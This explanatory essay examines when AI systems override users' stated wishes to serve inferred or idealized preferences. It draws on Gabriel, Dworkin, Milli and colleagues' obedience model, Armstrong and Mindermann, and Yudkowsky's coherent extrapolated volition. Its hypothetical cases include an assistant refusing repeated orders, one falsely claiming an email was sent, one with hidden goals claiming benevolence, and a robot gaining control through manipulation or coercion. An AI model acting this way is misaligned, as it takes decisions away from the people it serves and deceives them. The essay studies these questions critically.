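# When AI overrides what people ask for in order to serve what they would want

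## How an AI can come into conflict with people it is trying to help

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want, or what is good for them. These aims differ when someone wants something that is bad for them. The AI must then follow either what the person says or its own estimate of what would be better for them, which it may base on their past behaviour or on a guess at what they would want if they knew more. An AI that acts on its estimate can come into conflict with the people it serves, even though it isn't trying to take anything they own.

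Suppose an accountant, Ruth, believes that her manager presented her analysis to the board as his own work. Late one evening, she writes him a furious email and tells the AI assistant that handles her mail to send it. The assistant predicts that she will regret the email by morning and does not send it. When she repeats the order, it declines again and kindly tells her that she will be glad tomorrow.

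The angry email is an example from the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026 to base it on faithfulness to human intent, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage about the email in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI allows a model to point out that the user might regret the email, but warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. A prediction of what a user might eventually decide does not count as the user's decision, though Ruth's assistant has treated it as one.

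Sending the email can also be wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar example in its study of 1.5 million conversations. An AI drafts a confrontational message, and the user sends it as written and may later regret it.

### What a person says, shows and would want

An AI's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it serves. A stated wish is what a person says they want, in an instruction, a refusal or a correction. Ruth's order is a stated wish. An inferred preference is what her choices, orders and history lead the AI to conclude she wants. If Ruth wrote eleven angry emails this year and deleted nine of them the next morning, the assistant may infer that she would rather not send this one. An idealized preference is what she would want if she knew more, reasoned better or had reflected longer. Some writers call this an extrapolated preference, and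 one proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would apply the idea to humanity as a whole.

An AI can't infer what people want any more reliably from their behaviour than from their words. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes the attitude-behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do. Circumstances may constrain a person's actions, or the person may be trading one value against another. Li also cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants made choices that do not fit standard models of rational preference. Ruth's nine deleted emails could equally show that she changes her mind about such emails after a night's sleep or that she is afraid of her manager.

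A person's stated wishes can also conflict with each other. In another Model Spec example, a user asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, then later asks for a lava cake. OpenAI says the model should check with the user and order the cake if they confirm the exception. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that OpenAI wants the model to order cupcakes for a child's class without asking. Mowshowitz objects that people should be able to set firmer limits on themselves.

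*Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents DAWN, an end-to-end system that infers users' motives from their behaviour and generates actions from those insights. Its designers list paternalism among the risks and note that AI outputs often have an authoritative tone that hides the subjective judgments behind them. They suggest letting users edit what the system proposes.

### Six things an AI could aim at

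In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for an AI. With a few more details about Ruth's evening, these targets call for different actions. Her mail program has filled in the address of the whole finance department. One sentence of the email mentions a colleague's illness, which the colleague told her about in confidence. Ruth has not seen the slides that the manager showed to the board, but the assistant can open them, and they credit the analysis to her by name.

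| Target | The AI does | With Ruth's email, the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | sends it to the whole finance department |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means by the instruction | corrects the address and sends it to the manager |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer | leaves it in the drafts folder, because she usually deletes such emails by morning |
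| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | drops it, because a Ruth who had seen the slides would have no complaint |
| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for the person | withholds it and locks her work account so that she gets some sleep |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | cuts the sentence about the colleague's illness and sends the rest |

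The targets come from Gabriel but the actions do not, and other actions would fit some of the targets. For example, Gabriel includes autonomy and a sense of self-worth among the goods that widespread accounts of well-being recognize, so an assistant that aimed at Ruth's well-being might conclude that she should stand up to her manager.

Gabriel works down the list of targets, finding a fault in each. An AI that obeys literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. In the computer game CoastRunners, an AI trained to maximize its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following people's expressed intentions avoids this problem, but an intention can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, and a very fast system may have to act before anyone has formed one.

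An AI can use revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's behaviour, to judge what they want. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), efforts to align AI systems already tend to rely heavily on human preferences, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. But a person may click on a link that does them no good. Gabriel adds that people prefer things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. People also adapt to deprivation and come to want less than they deserve. Behaviour also provides little evidence of what people want in situations that rarely occur, such as emergencies, where a mistake could matter a great deal.

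To aim at informed preferences, an AI has to go beyond observation and apply what Gabriel calls a corrective lens to the preferences it observes. Someone has to choose that lens, and the corrected preferences may still be harmful. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a fully informed and perfectly logical person can have any aim, including self-harm. Aiming at objective well-being would rule out self-harm, but people can benefit from things they have no right to, such as stolen money. Gabriel settles on values because moral principles can combine the person's own direction with limits that protect others. This leaves open whose principles the AI should follow, and Gabriel looks for ones that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

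For conflicts like Ruth's, the important division in the list is between expressed intentions and the targets that come after them. An AI that aims at instructions or intentions can misunderstand Ruth, but once it understands her, it has no grounds to refuse. Under every later target, success depends on something other than what she says, so the AI can conclude that Ruth is wrong about what she wants, or that what she wants should not decide the matter. But an AI that stopped at intentions would have passed on the colleague's secret and accused a manager who had given Ruth the credit.

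### When an override is paternalism

An AI overrides a person when it acts, or refuses to act, against their stated wish because it judges another course better for them. The assistant overrides Ruth when it leaves the email in the drafts folder, drops it or locks her account. Cutting the sentence about the illness also goes against her wish, but the assistant does that for the colleague's sake, so it is not an override. Showing Ruth the slides and asking whether she still wants to send the email is not an override either. It is compatible with deference, which means letting the person decide what happens even when the AI would decide otherwise.

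Paternalism is interference with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y, by doing or omitting something, under three conditions:

- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- Y has not consented to it;
- X's only reason is a belief that it will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

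Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to pin down, and Ruth's case shows why. She can still send the email herself, so perhaps the assistant has only withheld its help. Dworkin leaves open a similar case, in which a wife hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. If the assistant falsely says it sent the email, it meets the condition, because Dworkin counts lying among the clear cases. The case also becomes clearer as more of a person's dealings go through the assistant and it becomes harder to bypass.

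The condition about consent also covers people who do not know what is happening to them, so an assistant that softened Ruth's wording would meet it even if she never noticed. If she had asked the assistant last month to hold her angry emails overnight, she would have consented to the delay. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which calls for AI systems that actively support human flourishing, accepts guidance that users authorize to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals. It rejects systems in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. The lava cake case is hard to classify under this distinction because the user consented earlier and now seems to be withdrawing that consent.

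Refusals that only look benevolent are not paternalistic, because they fail the condition about motive. If the assistant's developer blocks angry emails to avoid lawsuits, the block hinders Ruth just as much, but it isn't meant for her own good.

*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly. It counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty, and it includes conduct that is merely indifferent to the person's values. The assistant's refusal qualifies more easily under this definition. Dworkin thinks the choice of definition should depend on the problems at hand. The broader one suits an AI that controls much of what a person reads and sends.

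Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism, usually with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. Suppose nobody can warn him because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage and, if he does, would let him cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Dworkin presents these as views about when interference is justified. So does Arneson (1998) in *Paternalism*, where soft paternalism can justify restricting an action only if the person did not choose it substantially voluntarily. The labels can also describe acts, with soft paternalism interfering only with choices that are uninformed or not voluntary, and hard paternalism interfering with informed, voluntary choices too.

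Holding Ruth's email while she looks at the slides is soft paternalism. Refusing to send it after she has read them and repeated her order looks like hard paternalism, though a person in a rage may not be choosing quite voluntarily. But people often have good reason to be angry, and an AI that treated every strong emotion as a loss of voluntariness could describe almost any override as soft. Predicted regret does not show that a choice is involuntary, since people regret many choices they made freely and knowing what they were doing.

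It also matters whether the AI disputes Ruth's means or her ends. Weak paternalism, as Dworkin uses the term, corrects only choices that would defeat the person's own aims. If Ruth wants above all to keep her job, and the email would cost her the job, a weak paternalist could stop it. If she would rather lose the job than keep quiet, only a strong paternalist could stop it, on the ground that her priorities are mistaken. Liberals object to much paternalism, partly because they think people have a right to run their own lives.

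### Why more resources would not end the dispute

Many conflicts come from scarcity. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) gives the example of two people who each want at least one apple. They have no disagreement if there are two apples, but conflict may be inevitable if there is only one. Sarma concludes that an AI aligned with human values has to find outcomes that satisfy everyone, even if they don't all agree, and that its success depends partly on the physical resources it can use.

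Given enough room, people with incompatible ways of life can each follow their own, which settles many disagreements. It cannot settle the one between Ruth and her assistant, because both care about whether the email goes out tonight. Gabriel notes that people have preferences about other people's conduct, such as strangers' private behaviour, and that an AI which automatically counted such preferences could restrict the freedom of the people whose conduct is at issue. An AI that cares how Ruth's life goes has a preference of this kind itself. It wants her to act differently, and more resources would not satisfy that preference.

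Sociologists have long treated conflicts of interest and conflicts of value separately. Aubert (1963), in *Competition and dissensus*, described each type as having its own kind of resolution. Druckman and Zechmeister, in *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, define a conflict of interest as a difference over how to distribute a scarce resource. They propose that such a conflict intensifies when the parties explicitly derive their positions from opposed values.

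The final say is itself scarce, since only one party can have it on a given question. Nobody can produce more of it, so people can only divide it up, for example with a deference rule that sets out when an AI must obey, ask, warn or refuse and when it may act on its own judgment. Better tools can still lower the stakes. If Ruth could recall an unread email in the morning, the assistant would have much less reason to hold it back.

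### Three cases that look alike

Ruth can see only that she gave an order and the assistant did not carry it out. This could have several quite different causes.

The assistant might have alien goals. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI intent-aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. His usual example of an AI that isn't intent-aligned is one that wants a great many paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing. An assistant with a goal of its own might hold back Ruth's email because an argument could lead her firm to cancel its subscription, and it could still tell her that it was acting for her own good.

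Or the assistant might have misread Ruth. She deleted the nine emails out of fear, and tonight she has made up her mind, but the assistant takes the deletions as proof that she wants someone to stop her. It is still trying to do what she wants, so it fits Christiano's definition, which concerns what an AI is trying to do and allows for honest mistakes. Better information would correct its mistake, as long as it does not dismiss her protests as another outburst.

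Or the assistant might have understood Ruth correctly and overridden her anyway. It knows that she wants to send the email and understands the consequences, and it may well be right that she will regret it. Telling it more about Ruth would not help, because it has made no factual mistake. It gives her welfare more weight than her decision. It is trying to do what Ruth will want tomorrow instead of what she wants now, so whether it is intent-aligned depends on which of these "want" refers to.

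Ruth has no easy way to find out which assistant she has. The one that has misread her is as confident as the one that has understood her, and both would give her the same explanation. The following sections cover the AI that misreads a person and the AI that understands a person but overrides them anyway. They discuss alien goals mainly because people often cannot rule them out.

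## How inferring preferences from orders leads to disobedience

An AI that considers what people want, and not only what they ask for, can save them trouble. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 sessions in which people worked with AI agents, sending an average of about 17 messages per session. The results suggest that an agent could have anticipated a substantial share of the follow-up requests from the context of the project. But an agent that treats instructions as evidence of what people want also has a reason to disobey when other evidence outweighs the latest instruction.

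In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically when inferring people's preferences from their orders leads a robot, meaning any autonomous system, to disobey. In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

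### The person orders and the robot chooses

In each round of the model, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot then chooses which action to take. Both work towards the same reward, which measures how well the action serves the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences, so the robot has to learn them from the orders.

Each action has features, such as the price and length of a journey. The person's preferences are the weights they put on those features, and an action's reward is the weighted sum of its features. Milli and colleagues begin with a general model in which an action can affect later rounds, then simplify it by making the rounds independent, so the value of an action, Q, is its reward in the current round.

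A rational person always orders the best action. A noisily rational person orders better actions more often than worse ones, and makes more mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that they order action *a* is proportional to

exp(Q(*a*)/β)

where exp is the exponential function and β measures how erratic the person is. As β approaches zero, the person becomes fully rational. As it grows without limit, they come to choose at random. Suppose that β is 1 and there are two actions, one of them worth nothing. If the other is worth 1, the person orders it about 73% of the time. If it is worth 3, they order it about 95% of the time.

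Milli and colleagues compare a blindly obedient robot, which carries out every order, with a robot that estimates the person's weights from all the orders so far and takes the best action according to that estimate. Researchers call this kind of estimation inverse reinforcement learning. The second robot uses the latest order as more evidence about the weights and has no separate reason to carry it out.

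### Why disobedience can pay

The robot's obedience, O, is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra reward it can expect from its own choice compared with carrying out the order. When the robot obeys, its choice and the order are the same action, so there is no extra reward. Only disobeyed orders can contribute to Δ, so Δ can be above zero only if O is below 1.

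The best possible robot averages over all the weights the person might have, counting those more probable given the orders more heavily, and takes the action that scores best on this average. Its expected advantage is never negative, because it can always obey. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is fully rational.

If the person never makes a mistake, the robot can rule out any preferences that would make one of their orders a mistake. All the preferences that remain rank the current order first, so the robot obeys. A person who sometimes makes mistakes still orders good actions more often than bad ones, so the robot eventually learns what they prefer and follows an order only when it is the best one available. For this to work, the robot must have given the person's true preferences some probability at the start, and neither those preferences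 nor the person's tendency to make mistakes can change.

The theorem also assumes that reward depends only on which action the robot takes, so the person gains nothing from having made the decision and loses nothing when the robot overrules them. A designer could subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time the robot overrides an order, and the robot would then disobey only when it expected to gain more than that amount. But the designer would have to decide how much being overruled matters to someone, and could learn little about that from orders about journeys or emails.

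Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 actions, 10 features, a β of 2, and random weights and features. Their robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable. It earned more than a blindly obedient robot, and its advantage rose towards the highest possible level while its obedience fell. When the simulated people were more erratic, the robot gained more in the end but took longer to learn, because their orders were poorer evidence. The simulated people all followed the exponential formula exactly, so the simulations don't show whether real people do.

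### Four orders against one

Suppose Ruth's assistant can either send her angry emails at once or hold them until morning. Either sending is worth 1 to her and holding is worth 0, or the reverse. The assistant starts with even odds and assumes that β is 1. According to the formula, Ruth is *e* times (about 2.7 times) as likely to order the assistant to send an email if she prefers sending as she is if she prefers holding. Each order therefore shifts the odds by a factor of *e* towards the option she names.

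On four earlier evenings, Ruth told the assistant to hold an angry email. Tonight she tells it to send one.

| Order | Ruth says | Odds after the order | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | 2.7 to 1 for holding | holds |
| 2 | hold | 7.4 to 1 for holding | holds |
| 3 | hold | 20 to 1 for holding | holds |
| 4 | hold | 55 to 1 for holding | holds |
| 5 (tonight) | send | 20 to 1 for holding | holds |
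| 6 | send | 7.4 to 1 for holding | holds |
| 7 | send | 2.7 to 1 for holding | holds |
| 8 | send | even | could do either |
| 9 | send | 2.7 to 1 for sending | sends |

Tonight the assistant expects a reward of about 0.95 from holding the email and 0.05 from sending it. If the formula describes Ruth correctly and her preference is fixed, the assistant is right to hold the email. She gives the wrong order about 27% of the time, so an obedient assistant would average 0.73 per evening, and one that had learned her preference would get 1.

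But Ruth may have changed her mind. The model treats her weights as fixed, so a change of mind looks the same as a series of mistakes. The assistant will keep holding her emails until she has told it more than four times to send them. The longer it has worked for her, the harder it is to correct. If she had ordered it to hold forty emails in the past, she would have to order it to send forty-one before it obeyed.

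A designer can fix part of this problem by having the assistant assume that preferences can change. If it assumes a 5% chance that Ruth's preference has flipped between any two orders, three consecutive orders to send are enough to make it send, however long she previously told it to hold. But the assistant then also obeys more of her mistaken orders, and the designer has to know how often people change their minds.

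In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data on this from 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants named new experiences they were planning and rated six preferences that each experience might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A single rate of change would therefore fit badly, since someone's preferences may be stable for months and then several may shift at once.

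Current AI models also tend to fall back on old preferences, though they don't count orders as Ruth's assistant does. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Some of the users' preferences changed after a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, which the users mentioned without saying what they now preferred. When they answered wrongly, all 25 models in the main test chose the outdated preference disproportionately often. On average, it made up 29.2% of their wrong answers, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. In a version where the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, the figure was 47.7%.

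Models answered much more accurately when the user stated the change plainly. In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models answered 27% and 58% of the questions correctly. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores to 49% and 69%. The questions are hard by design, so the improvement matters more than the scores. A weak model can miss even a clear statement. In *When Context Changes* (2026), users explicitly updated a preference and later mentioned the old one as something they used to prefer. Moving that mention closer to the question raised the small model Qwen2.5-7B's share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none.

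*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which draws on records of real users' online activity, warns against dismissing a new preference as noise when there is still little evidence for it. Ruth's first order to send an email is such early evidence. An assistant can't tell from one order whether her preference has changed or the order is a lapse, but it can ask her.

People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before settling on thrillers. They consider learners whose average loss from choosing worse options shrinks towards zero over time. When such a learner faces the same options repeatedly, an observer can do well by simply assuming that the latest choice is the best one. The observer's total loss is then at most one unit more than the learner's.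 An assistant that used this method would be close to obedient. One that gave every past choice equal weight would keep recommending genres the viewer had tried and dropped.

The observer can find out which option is best for such a person, but not reliably by how much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating the full reward function, there is a learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time. Without knowing how much better one option is than another, an assistant can't trade one good against another in an unfamiliar situation, so it lacks good grounds to overrule someone there.

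### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

Misspecification is an error in the robot's model of the person. One such error is a wrong value of β, which means misjudging how often the person makes mistakes. This error doesn't affect the robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate. In Ruth's example, β changes how far each order shifts the odds, but the option with more orders still has the higher odds.

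The optimal robot is more fragile, because it also relies on what it assumed before the first order. Suppose Ruth's assistant starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favor of holding her email, perhaps because most users regret their angry emails. If it assumes that β is 1, three orders to send are enough to outweigh those odds, but if it wrongly assumes that β is 10, it needs thirty. An assistant that underestimates how reliably Ruth's orders reflect what she wants will keep treating her as a typical user through many orders to the contrary.

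An error about which features matter can do more harm. Suppose a travel-booking assistant assumes that people only want quick, cheap journeys, and has to learn how much they care about speed and price. Ruth is afraid of flying, so she orders a train ticket even though the flight is quicker and cheaper. No matter how much she cares about speed or price, the assistant rates the flight higher, so it concludes that her order is a mistake. Repeating the order doesn't help, because the assistant can't represent her fear of flying.

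In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues call this "rebellion regret". Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. More features give a robot more ways to explain an order as a sensible choice, so it treats fewer orders as mistakes. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple.

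They also devised a test for missing features, based on how the maximum likelihood robot responds to its first order. The weights that best explain a single order make that order the right choice, so this robot obeys its first order unless no possible weights would make it right. If any robot that infers preferences from orders would obey the first order, this one will too. The optimal robot might not, because its initial assumptions can lead it to disobey from the start.

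The test works as follows:

1. The robot obeys every order during a burn-in period, which lasted ten rounds in the simulations.
2. For each of these orders, it works out what it would have done if that order had been the first and only one it had received.
3. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimate after the burn-in.
4. If it would have disobeyed more than a few, its model probably lacks something that the person cares about, and it goes on obeying.

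Robots that used the test did better than the others when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The travel assistant would probably fail the test if Ruth often took the train during the burn-in, and would then book whatever she asked for. If her first ten journeys were all too short for a flight, it would pass and might overrule her on the eleventh. A robot that lacked only one of ten features would also usually pass, because with ten possible actions and nine features, some set of weights almost always makes any given action the best. And because the test runs only at the start, it would not detect that Ruth began to care about something new a year later.

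Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Three of them also helped develop the off-switch game, a model of when a robot would let a person switch it off. Other researchers have looked for designs that guarantee a robot will defer to people, whatever it infers about their preferences.

### Why behaviour cannot show which choices are mistakes

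Real people make systematic errors, such as putting off unpleasant tasks, so they are not noisily rational. A robot that expects only random errors can mistake a systematic one for a preference. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), later theoretical work found that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to wrong conclusions about what people want. In some settings, even a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the conclusions.

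A robot could try to learn how people make mistakes at the same time as it learns what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both. The paper divides a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function is compatible with any actions given a suitable planner.

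Here are three explanations that fit everything Ruth has ever done:

- she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, including writing angry emails and deleting them;
- she is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of everything she does;
- she wants nothing at all and would act in the same way whatever happened.

Watching her for longer would not rule any of them out, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

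All three explanations are absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because the program needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner barely lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Ruth wants from its exact opposite.

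Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that a realistic explanation would be much longer because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They give an example from poker in which Alice has a strong hand and calls instead of folding, although Bob has been betting very confidently. She may want to win the money and have worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These opposite goals both lead her to call. An observer who could see how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell which goal she had, but would first have to know what each step in her thinking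 meant.

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI also needs these assumptions, which nobody can derive from observation alone. In some areas they are easy to supply. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that successfully used inferred rewards to predict trajectories and guide self-driving vehicles. Almost everyone would agree that drivers want to arrive without crashing, but people disagree much more about whether it is a mistake to send an angry email to one's manager.

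An AI can also adopt such an assumption without anyone noticing. The DAWN system from *Behavior Latticing* takes screenshots of people's computer use over several days, turns them into observations and looks for patterns or tensions that suggest a motive. Twelve people rated its proposed actions 4.60 out of 7 for meeting the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task at hand, and rated both kinds equally useful in the short term. In another trial, nine people on average somewhat agreed that the system's inferences were accurate.

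One participant read that the time he spent cooking with friends conflicted with his research, and that this was bad for him. He agreed about the conflict but didn't think it was a problem. The screenshots were evidence of how he divided his time, but not that he ought to cook less. Another participant found that several inferences about her were skewed because the system had collected data on her only during spring break. DAWN's participants could say when an inference was wrong, but an assistant that acted on such inferences without asking might have started declining the first participant's dinner invitations.

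Armstrong and Mindermann also draw a darker conclusion from the argument of Milli and colleagues. If a robot serves an irrational person better by sometimes disobeying, it may serve them better still by taking control. In their model, the robot can change the person's behavior by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. A person who isn't fully rational gets less of what they want than they could, so the robot scores higher by making them pursue their goals perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model does not yet include mental integrity or self-determination, the obvious grounds for objecting to such control.

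### When the AI helps to form the preference

All these methods assume that the person already has preferences for the AI to discover. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people partly form their preferences by interacting with other people, tools and AI systems. They cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. People also come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference to begin with. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw in their feeds altered the emotions they expressed.

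An AI that overrides orders may help produce the evidence from which it infers what people want. Suppose that, over several months, an assistant holds back the angry emails Ruth tells it to send. She may come to value the delay, or she may give up asking. Either way, she gives fewer orders to send such emails, and the assistant's estimate of what she wants seems more and more accurate. But its records can't show how far it discovered her preference rather than creating it.

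Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as having several layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. Ruth may want relief tonight, want to keep her job, and see herself as someone who stands up to bullies. An assistant that infers a single set of weights has to combine these layers, and it can't tell from her orders which should prevail.

The objection has limits, because many preferences are stable enough to learn, and Kanwal and Tran accept that simpler models may be adequate for systems with little lasting influence. They also think an AI can't avoid influencing people, and they propose limiting how far and how fast it may shift someone's preferences, compared with how those preferences would have developed otherwise. Someone has to choose that comparison. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor, but if a person is addicted, leaving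 their preferences alone could harm them.

They also propose that people should be able to endorse the outcome when they look back on it. An assistant could meet this condition by changing Ruth until she approved of what it had done, so the limit on influence has to rule that out. Even within such constraints, the system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it has to estimate, and it may overrule them to do so.

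When the system is unsure what someone wants, Kanwal and Tran recommend that it preserve the person's options and their control over what happens next. In Ruth's case these two goals conflict, because holding the email leaves both options open until morning, but only sending it gives her control tonight.

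## How idealizing people's values widens the gap

An AI that infers Ruth's preferences from her orders can misjudge her, but if its model of her is roughly right, more orders will correct it. An AI that aims at her idealized preference is pursuing something Ruth has never chosen. Her orders show what she actually wants, but the AI already expects her to be wrong, so more orders may not correct its mistakes.

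Suppose an assistant puts the odds at 20 to 1 that a better-informed Ruth would hold her angry email. When it treated her orders as evidence of her current preference, three orders to send the email were enough to outweigh such odds. But Ruth has not seen the slides, so the assistant now expects her to order it to send the email 95% of the time, whatever her better-informed self would prefer. Her order is equally likely either way, so the odds stay at 20 to 1 however often she repeats it. If the assistant instead expects the order 95% of the time when her better-informed self would agree and 90% of the time when it would not, each order is weak evidence, and Ruth has to give it 56 times to outweigh the odds.

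Ruth can still prove some of the assistant's predictions wrong, for example by wanting to send the email even after it shows her the slides. But this test depends on the assistant telling her what it knows, and it only works for knowledge she can take in. It can't check a prediction about what she would think after fifty years of reflection, because nobody can show her that.

### Fred and the two boxes

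The best-known example of idealization comes from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him what he asked for would not help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky lists several things a helper could do, including advising Fred to ask for box B, letting him look inside both boxes, handing him box B, and quietly moving the diamond into box A. The first two leave the decision to Fred. Handing him box B overrides his request, though he would approve as soon as he opened it. Moving the diamond gives him both the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, but he never learns that he guessed wrong.

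Fred's aim stays the same, and only his belief about the boxes is mistaken. Loeb (1995) has a similar example, in which someone wants to see a man hanged until they learn he is the defence attorney, not the accused.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred's values change too. Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

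Few people would want the AI to help Fred here, but for the simpler reason that Steve would die. The example is harder to accept as an account of what Fred wants, because the AI has found two conflicting attitudes in him and let his ideal of himself prevail over his hatred. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* acknowledges this difficulty. It lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge, with some increase in self-control. It adds that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

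In Ruth's case, the idealized version of her depends heavily on the answer. With less anger she would drop the email, but with less fear of her manager she might have sent one months ago. She may wish she were both calmer and braver, so an assistant that removes only the anger or only the fear from its picture of her would be following her wish to be a better person either way.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

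Yudkowsky proposed idealization as a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, the AI would predict what humanity would want if:

- we knew more, as Fred would if he had looked inside the boxes;
- we thought faster or better, like someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks and would see a simpler way after another week's thought;
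- we were more the people we wished we were, as Fred would be without his hatred;
- we had grown up farther together, so that the prediction includes how people would influence each other.

The AI would count only the desires that people would want it to count, and it would act where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, meaning a starting procedure. Its main purpose is to find out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a set of laws, a different AI or no AI at all.

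Two of Yudkowsky's three terms for what can go wrong with an extrapolation are spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when Ruth might come to forgive her manager or to despise him, depending on events nobody can foresee. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would not want a banana if they had one but would complain if they had none. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses a more serious version, in which you know that you will prefer to be single if you marry and to be married if you stay single. More information would not help you, because you already know how each choice would turn out.

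Distance depends on how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and on how firm the steps leading to it are. CEV would extrapolate the wishes of whole populations and would probably leave Ruth's mail alone, but an assistant that idealized her individual values would face the same problem.

| Distance | What the assistant concludes about Ruth | How she could check it |
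|---|---|---|
| None | she wants to send the email, as she has decided | she already knows |
| Short | she would drop it because the slides credit her | by looking at the slides |
| Medium | she would drop it because she would come to think resentment harms her more than her manager does | by spending a long time on the arguments |
| Long | she would drop it for reasons that only a far more powerful mind could follow | she could not |

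Yudkowsky thinks a human helping someone should stay close to what that person currently wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people predict each other badly and have an evolved tendency to meddle in each other's lives. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence. He thinks a genie that explained why Fred's wish was dangerous, then granted it when Fred indignantly ordered it to, would be little better than a murder weapon.

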